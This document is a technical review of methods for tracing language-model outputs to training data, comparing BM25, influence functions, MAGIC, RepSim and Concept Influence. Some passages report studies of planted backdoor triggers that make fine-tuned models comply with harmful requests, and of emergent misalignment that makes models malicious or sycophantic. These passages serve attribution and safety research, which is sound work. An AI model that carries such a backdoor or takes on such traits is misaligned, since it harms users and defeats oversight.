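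Only 41% of the 4,701 runs had an exact match. The share was 67% for text about drugs and 25% for nuclear physics. The search software divided text into tokens differently from Pythia, so it may have missed some matches. But the excerpts came from the training data and the model sometimes repeated them, which probably raised the match rate.

The model must still have learned from its training to produce the unmatched phrases, perhaps by combining many texts. An exact search returns nothing for these phrases, and a BM25 search would return only the documents that share the most words with them.

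### Two rankings of the same documents

Anders and colleagues compared a full BM25 ranking with a full influence ranking. With help from Google's Gemini model, they wrote 100 prompts, such as "The capital city of France is" and "A cat's favorite activity is usually", and had six small models complete them. The largest model, Qwen3-1.7B, has 1.7 billion weights. For each prompt and response, they ranked the same 100,000 web documents, cut to 300 tokens each, once by BM25 and once by EK-FAC influence.

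The table shows how far the rankings agreed for OLMo2-1B, along with the agreement one would expect from two unrelated rankings.

| Comparison | Share of documents | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| In the top 100 of both rankings | 11% | 0.1% |
| BM25's top 100 that are in influence's top 1,000 | 34% | 1% |
| Influence's top 100 that are in BM25's top 1,000 | 28% | 1% |
| BM25's top 100 that are in influence's top 20,000 | about 80% | 20% |
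| Influence's top 100 that are in BM25's top 20,000 | about 65% | 20% |

The two rankings overlap far more than they would by chance, so BM25 picks up something that the influence estimate also measures. But BM25's top 100 omits, on average, 89 of the 100 documents with the highest estimated influence.

The average also hides large differences between prompts, from almost complete agreement between the rankings to none. The top three documents were nearly the same for "Renewable energy sources include", but entirely different for "If you look closely, you will notice". This may be because only the first prompt names a subject. Anders and colleagues did not group their prompts by topic, so they can't say when BM25 is good enough. For a prompt about opening a locked door, both methods mostly found relevant text, but BM25 ranked a document on Scrum, a way of organising software projects, third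 out of 100,000, while the influence estimate ranked it 9,772nd.

The experiment's design limits what the overlap can show about causes. The influence scores have no sign, so a document that made the response less likely could rank as highly as one that made it more likely. The training data for Qwen, Llama and Gemma is unpublished, so the scores for those models may describe documents they were not trained on. Both rankings are also estimates. Anders and colleagues did not retrain any model, so they measured agreement between two methods, not the true effect of any document.

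Anders and colleagues found that agreement between the two rankings depended on the influence estimate. With plain gradient products, which leave out curvature, the overlap between the top-100 lists fell from 11% to 1%. They take this as a sign that better influence estimates agree more with BM25. That would support using BM25, but they compared only three estimates, on one model.

### BM25 as a first filter

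Calculating influence for a single prompt took about an hour on 16 graphics processors. Anders and colleagues estimate that 1,000 prompts and a billion documents would take about 20 days on 1,024 newer processors. A natural way to save computation is to use BM25 to select candidate documents and calculate influence only for those.

To test this idea, they measured AUC, the chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. For each query, they took BM25's top 100 documents as positives and 100 random documents as negatives, then scored all 200 by influence. The AUC was 0.83. When they instead took the positives from the top of the influence ranking and scored with BM25, the AUC was only 0.63.

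Anders and colleagues conclude that filtering with BM25 and refining with influence is a promising combination. The figure of 0.83 partly supports this, because the documents BM25 finds usually have more estimated influence than random ones, so the filter wouldn't fill the candidate list with irrelevant text. But 0.83 doesn't measure how many influential documents the filter discards, and the influence calculation can't recover them. The figure of 0.63 is a better guide to that loss.

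As the table above shows, using BM25 to select 1,000 documents, or 1% of the collection, for the influence calculation would keep only 28 of the 100 most influential. Selecting 20,000 would keep about 65, but the calculation would have to cover a fifth of the data. BM25's AUC may slightly understate its performance, because the researchers pooled scores from all the queries, and BM25 scores tend to be higher for longer queries.

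Grosse and colleagues used a variant of BM25 as a filter in some of their 2023 experiments, picking 10,000 candidate sequences for each query before calculating influence. They warned that this step biases the results significantly. If two queries have different influential sequences, the cause may be the filter and not the model. The filter would also hide what they considered some of the most interesting cases, in which a model generalises between abstractly related texts that share few words.

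A strict BM25 filter would have discarded many of the sentences that Dai and colleagues found most influential for grammar. On average, those sentences had only about half the BM25 score of the sentences that BM25 selected, yet removing them did much more damage. The case for a filter is stronger for factual questions, because Nadkarni and colleagues showed that the documents BM25 selects can have a large effect on what a model learns. They suggest that influence functions could help choose which documents to replace in experiments like theirs.

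Another way to save computation is to sample documents without looking at their words. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty's study of which kinds of writing support a model's social reasoning. They sampled 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's training data, across 576 categories, and added up the estimated influence in each category. Answers to questions about social situations depended unusually heavily on literature, customer support and other writing about people. They then made the model "unlearn" the most influential literary documents, and its score on those questions fell further than when it unlearned random documents from the same category. Sampling avoids BM25's bias towards shared words, but it leaves out more than 99% of the documents, so it is better for comparing kinds of text than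 for finding the document that influenced a particular answer.

### Agreement among twelve methods

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, advise against using BM25 as a filter for gradient-based methods. They compared twelve methods of scoring training documents, in four families based on gradients, the model's own activations, separate embedding models, or shared words (including BM25). They fine-tuned seven base models on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents with every method.

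In one test, Schoenegger and Roth used only one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods from the same family. Across families, it rose above 65% only when they paired a word-based method with an embedding model. They therefore recommend that anyone who needs a low-compute filter choose one from the same family as the final method.

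This does not necessarily contradict Anders and colleagues' proposal, because the two studies measured different things. A random sample of 1,000 documents contains few that are closely related to any one query, so the pairwise test mostly compares how the methods order weakly related text. Anders and colleagues looked at the top of a much longer list. Two methods could agree on the obvious matches and still order everything else differently. Schoenegger and Roth also used BM25 in an unusual way. They scored each document against the training documents and compared the resulting lists of scores, so two texts counted as similar if they resembled the same training documents.

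Low agreement with BM25 does not by itself show that BM25 is wrong, because gradient-based methods can also disagree with each other. Over the full rankings, plain gradient products had almost no correlation with gradient-based scores that correct for curvature.

Schoenegger and Roth also read 60 sets of results to see what the methods were matching. BM25 often picked documents because they shared an instruction template, such as a request to write as a given persona. Other methods more often grouped examples by the behaviour they teach. Some grouped refusals of unsafe requests with replies about the date the model's knowledge ends, although the two share no topic.

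### Models that respond to wording

Part of the overlap between BM25 and influence may arise because language models are also sensitive to shared words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with groups of three sentences: an original, a paraphrase, and a sentence that used most of the same words as the original but meant something else. A model's activations for the original were often closer to those for the third sentence than to those for the paraphrase. This happened at every depth of the network, though less in the later layers.

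A second experiment is more relevant to influence because it changed the models' weights. Rizwan and colleagues used an editing method to alter one fact at a time, then asked about unrelated facts. The model's top answer changed for 56.6% of these questions when they were worded like the edited fact and for 49.3% when they were worded differently.

If ordinary training has a similar side effect, a document will tend to have more influence on text that shares its wording, even when their subjects differ. BM25 would then track some real influence without finding the source of any claim. But the difference was only about seven percentage points, and the edits also disturbed nearly half of the differently worded prompts, so shared wording can explain only a small part of how a change in the weights spreads. Rizwan and colleagues did not calculate influence scores, so a more direct test would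 be to paraphrase Anders and colleagues' queries and see whether the influence rankings change as much as BM25's do.

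## How far influence estimates can be trusted

BM25's failure to explain a model's behaviour doesn't show that gradient-based methods can. Earlier tests gave reasons to doubt them: saturation hides facts that a model learned early, the performance of standard gradient methods fell sharply on CATT's longer documents, and TrackStar sometimes ranked irrelevant web pages first. Better software might fix such problems. A more basic problem is that the mathematics behind influence functions assumes a kind of training that large models don't receive.

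The formula holds only if training reaches the lowest possible loss and the same data always produces the same weights. But, as Zhu and Cangelosi explain, developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and different starting weights lead to different models. The formula also needs the loss to curve upwards in every direction from its lowest point, but a large network has many flat directions, in which the weights can move without changing the loss. The curvature in those directions is zero, so the formula would divide by zero.

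### The question that influence functions answer

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much each of these problems matters. They compared influence estimates with the results of removing one training example and retraining, and split the difference into five parts:

- Retraining normally starts from the original random weights, whereas the formula describes a shift away from the finished ones.
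- The constant that software adds to the curvature, to avoid dividing by zero, acts as a penalty on moving far from the finished weights.
- If the original training stopped early, much of the change after further training comes from the extra training and not from the missing example.
- The formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- The software only approximates the inverse of the curvature matrix.

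In every neural network they tested, the first three parts accounted for most of the difference. The last two, which are the only real calculation errors, were at least ten times smaller in most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give fairly accurate answers to a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To calculate it for example *i*, one starts from the finished weights θ*ₛ* and looks for new weights θ that minimise

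change in predictions on the training data − ε × loss(*i*; θ) + (λ/2) × |θ − θ*ₛ*|².

Subtracting the loss on example *i* pushes the model to do worse on that example, while the other two terms keep its predictions and weights close to what they were. The PBRF therefore describes how the trained model would change if it partly forgot one example and otherwise changed as little as possible.

The table shows how well influence estimates for handwritten digits matched each kind of test. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

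| Network | Retrained from the original weights | Retrained from the finished weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The researchers removed only 20 randomly chosen examples per network, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the estimates clearly failed to predict full retraining. The study's only language model was a two-layer transformer, for which early stopping caused the largest part of the mismatch. Grosse and colleagues later adopted the PBRF as the explicit target of their estimates for much larger language models.

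Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for many purposes, such as finding examples with wrong labels. It is less suited to explaining where an answer came from. If a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, an engineer may want to know whether it would have given the same answer without training on a certain page. A model trained without that page might have learned the same error from other pages, but the PBRF can't show this because it starts from a model that has already learned the error.

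### One training run among many

Developers usually train a large model once. If they trained it again on the same documents in a different order, it might answer "Canberra" instead of "Sydney". *f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all give inconsistent scores when only the order of the data changes, so a document's score from one run is partly due to chance.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) propose treating each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, and predicting how removing an example would change that distribution. On this view, influence functions often fail to match the results of retraining because the effect of one example is tiny compared with the variation between runs.

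Suppose that removing a page raises the average loss on "Canberra" by 0.01, and that this loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the runs were independent, one would need about 800 runs with the page and 800 without it for the effect to be twice its standard error. *LoRIF* reduced this noise by giving the runs it compared the same starting weights and data order. It still trained 2,550 models to measure the effects of 50 examples, from a training set of only 1,024 text sequences.

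Removing an example can also make a model less predictable without changing its average answer much. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a data point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. Ranking points by their effect on the average prediction would have put a different point first.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also offer a new justification for influence functions that does not require a single best set of weights. They follow the exact effect of an example's weight through every step of one training run. If training lasts long enough and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, this effect approaches the influence function, apart from a component along the flat directions. In a network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the exact effect and the influence function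 reached about 90% late in training. But the proof requires training to settle into a minimum, which usually doesn't happen with large language models, and the experiments used only small networks.

### MAGIC

An engineer who asks why a deployed model said "Sydney" wants to know about that particular model, and may have little interest in the average behaviour across hypothetical training runs. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) make this question precise by fixing the starting weights, the order of the examples and everything else about training except the data. Removing an example then has one effect, which a method could in principle predict perfectly.

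MAGIC calculates the influence function exactly by working backwards through the training run. It starts with the gradient of the query's loss at the finished weights. For the last training step, it calculates how the query's loss would have changed if each example in that step had counted slightly more or less. It then carries the gradient back through that step and repeats the calculation for each earlier step, back to the first. An example's influence is the sum of its results across all steps. Unlike TracIn, MAGIC accounts for how an early change to the weights alters every later step.

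To test MAGIC, the researchers removed random parts of the training data, retrained the model, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma 2B, a language model with two billion weights, fine-tuned with LoRA. Existing methods reached about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the actual losses in absolute terms, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC were of the wrong order of magnitude.

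The poor results for TRAK and EK-FAC are consistent with the removal experiments described earlier, in which the examples these methods ranked highest often mattered. A random 1% of the data contains few of those examples, so predicting its effect also requires accurate scores for the many examples with small effects.

MAGIC's accuracy declines as more data is removed, most visibly at 20%, because it still uses a straight-line approximation to predict effects. It also works only if training is "smooth", meaning that a small change in the weight of an example never causes an erratic change in the result. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, although researchers can often modify them to be. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data from those steps.

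The main obstacle to using MAGIC is computation, since each query takes three to five times as much as training the model. For a single query, this can be faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, which need a large initial computation but little more for each additional query. But tracing all 5,415 facts in Chang and colleagues' study would take as much computation as about 16,000 to 27,000 training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many queries. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the underlying calculation, applied it to models with up to two billion weights. MAGIC's language-model tests covered only the fine-tuning of existing models, so they could not trace anything those models had learned in pretraining.

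### Many copies of the same fact

Even if the influence score for each document is perfectly accurate, the scores can mislead when a fact appears many times. Suppose a model chooses between "Canberra" and "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, and initially gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.1. It then trains once on each of ten copies of a sentence stating the right answer. Each copy raises the logit of "Canberra", relative to that of "Sydney", by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the current probability of "Canberra". The table shows the effect of removing copies and retraining. The last column multiplies the effect of removing one copy by the number removed.

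| Copies left | Probability of "Canberra" | Rise in loss | Rise predicted by adding single effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.875 | – | – |
| 9 | 0.859 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.720 | 0.195 | 0.094 |
| 3 | 0.528 | 0.504 | 0.132 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.848 | 0.151 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 2.169 | 0.188 |

Removing one of the ten copies changes almost nothing. The model still answers "Canberra" with seven removed, but switches to "Sydney" with eight removed. Each copy would correctly receive a tiny influence score, but the ten scores add up to less than a tenth of the effect of removing all ten copies together.

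Adding copies leads to the opposite error. The first copy lowers the loss by 0.76, so one might expect ten to lower it by 7.6, but they lower it by only 2.17. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes this case, in which two near-duplicates each look highly influential but adding both has roughly the same effect as adding one. It proposes a method that corrects for such overlaps. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the method's estimates matched the results of retraining without groups of examples much better than earlier influence methods did.

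Most methods estimate a group's influence by adding up the individual scores of its examples, because this requires little computation. As *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out, one set of scores then serves for groups of any size. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows for linear regression that a single ranking can miss the group with the largest joint effect. Removing the top example, refitting the model and rescoring the rest can find groups that the single ranking misses, but this would take far too much computation for a large language model. Bae and colleagues also found that the error from the straight-line approximation rises sharply as more examples are removed.

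A BM25 search that finds one exact copy of a training example will normally find the others, so an engineer could remove them all and retrain the model. The search would still miss pages that state the same fact in other words, and only retraining would show whether the copies affected the model's answer.

### When similar activations worked better

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions often failed even at simple fine-tuning tasks. They used LoRA to fine-tune the seven-billion-weight chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. In one task, they mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones and tried to trace harmful replies to them. In another, they tried to trace outputs to training examples of the same type, such as sentences expressing the same emotion. In a third, they planted "backdoors", trigger phrases that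 make the model comply with harmful requests, and looked for training examples with the same trigger.

They compared three gradient-based methods with RepSim, which ranks training examples by how closely the model's internal activations for them match those for the query. The table shows how often the top-ranked example was of the right kind. The "gradients" columns give the best of the three gradient-based methods.

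| Task | Llama 2, gradients | Llama 2, RepSim | Mistral, gradients | Mistral, RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of the data | 95.0% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 100% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 7.3% | 97.7% | 21.2% | 96.0% |
| Emotions | 33.2% | 88.5% | 43.8% | 92.2% |
| Grammatical changes | 39.0% | 100% | 54.1% | 100% |
| Arithmetic problems | 99.0% | 100% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Backdoors, one trigger | 73.0% | 100% | 82.0% | 100% |
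| Backdoors, five triggers | 42.6% | 100% | 20.0% | 95.7% |

On Llama 2, the gradient-based methods were no better than guessing, which would have been right 8% of the time when harmful examples made up 8% of the data. RepSim's lead was smaller further down the list. On Mistral, its top 20 included 16.1% of the harmful examples, compared with 10.8% for the best gradient-based method.

Judging the methods by these labels assumes that the examples of the right kind were the ones that influenced the model. Li and colleagues partly tested this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. For emotions and grammar, RepSim's selections produced more accurate models. This shows that the selected examples were useful for training, but Li and colleagues didn't remove them from the original data to see whether the outputs changed.

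Li and colleagues give three explanations for the failures. One is that the constant added to the curvature matrix is so large relative to the matrix that the correction has almost no effect. Consistent with this, methods with and without the correction performed similarly in their tests. But when Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models from scratch, K-FAC was the best gradient-based method on all four grammatical phenomena, and the plain cosine of gradients, which has no curvature correction, was consistently the weakest. So the correction can matter, at least with a different curvature approximation and without LoRA.

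Another explanation is that it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged. The accuracy of the gradient-based methods fluctuated between checkpoints, while RepSim's stayed high.

Li and colleagues' third explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is that a change in the weights may not correspond to a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless examples moved its weights by a distance of 0.13 and changed the rate at which it complied with harmful requests by 0.24 percentage points. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the weights equally far but raised the rate by 90.7 points. Distance is therefore a poor measure of behaviour, but influence scores also depend on the direction of the shift, so two equally large shifts can receive very different scores.

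Later results favour gradients more but are still mixed. In Yu and colleagues' tests with invented functions, EK-FAC did much better than activation similarity. In most of Sindlinger and colleagues' comparisons, average influence over many sentences was higher for text with the relevant property than for other text. They still warn that unreliable scores could lead people to pay authors unfairly or blame the wrong data.

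### Format and content

One of Li and colleagues' examples suggests that the gradients may have been matching the format of the reply. They traced a reply that gave numbered steps for insider trading. The top result from one gradient-based method was a numbered list of ways to recycle paper, while RepSim's was numbered instructions for another crime. Training on the harmless recycling list could still make the model more likely to produce a numbered list, and many of the tokens in the reply depend on that format.

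*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, published in September 2026, separates the effects of subject and format. The researchers took questions from five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading, mathematics, science and computer code, and rewrote each set in seven answer formats. Each format was a binary judgement (such as true or false), a choice of four options (such as A to D), or structured data in JSON. With the resulting 35 datasets, they could compare pairs that shared a subject or a format but not both.

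The comparison used gradients on the answers for 64 examples per dataset. It averaged the cosines between the gradients for every pair of examples, one from each dataset. It left out the layers that store the vocabulary, so shared answer words could not produce the match directly. Because individual gradients are noisy, the average was divided by the geometric mean of the two datasets' internal similarities. For example, a raw cosine of 0.04 between two datasets that each have an internal similarity of 0.1 becomes 0.4.

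The corrected cosine between datasets with the same format but different subjects was about 0.4. It was about zero between datasets with the same questions but different classes of format, no higher than between datasets that shared neither questions nor format class. The pattern held in eight models with 1 to 13 billion weights, and from early pretraining to the end of fine-tuning.

The researchers also examined data that LESS had selected from a pool of 270,000 training examples. Letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selections for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, as in the pool. Worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the selections for a test of step-by-step reasoning, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in those for a short-answer test. This is evidence against the view that LESS finds examples that teach the reasoning skill being tested. The selections may still have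 improved the models' scores, since practice with a test's format can help.

This experiment is weaker evidence about fact tracing. It treats two trivia questions as having the same subject even if one is about Australia and the other about jazz, so it doesn't show whether gradients can find the sentence that taught a particular fact. It also used plain cosines on fine-tuning examples, without the correction that TrackStar uses to give less weight to a shared template.

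### Tracing a concept instead of a text

If format dominates the loss on a whole reply, one remedy is to trace something other than that loss. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trace an internal concept. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice, by comparing the activations for text with and without it. If **v** is such a direction and *a*(*q*) the model's activations for the query, the score becomes

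concept influence(*i*) = gradient of (**v** · *a*(*q*)) · *H*⁻¹*gᵢ*.

This differs from the standard formula only in replacing the gradient of the query's loss with the gradient of the concept's strength.

One query asked how to take revenge, and the model's violent reply also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the influential training examples by theme. The top themes were legal terms, tax relief and food under the standard influence function, while those under Concept Influence included oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

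Researchers tested Concept Influence on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned models with seven and eight billion weights on four datasets, each half harmful and half normal. They then removed the examples each method ranked highest, retrained the models, and had another language model rate how "evil" or sycophantic the replies were. Removing these examples substantially lowered the scores for every dataset, and Concept Influence worked better than standard influence functions throughout.

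This is stronger evidence than matching labels because the researchers changed the data and measured the result. It also partly answers Li and colleagues, since standard influence functions worked too. But half of the data was harmful, and gradient-based methods had also done well at that proportion in Li and colleagues' work.

Concept Influence is no faster than the standard method. It took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, while the standard method took 1,161, excluding the time to prepare the curvature matrix. A much simpler method, which only measures how strongly each training example activates the concept, took 57 seconds. It was competitive when the training examples resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when they did not, for example when training on wrong solutions to maths problems had made the model malicious.

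On a real conversation dataset, the simple method did best. Fine-tuning on all of the data raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the simple method rated safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions when the researchers kept more than 10% of the data. It did slightly worse when they kept very little, though the difference was within the margin of error.

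The method requires someone to know which concept to trace and to find a direction for it. That is practical for broad traits such as malice or flattery, the only ones Kowal and colleagues tested by retraining. An engineer tracing the answer "Sydney" would need a direction for something much narrower, such as the belief that Sydney is Australia's capital.
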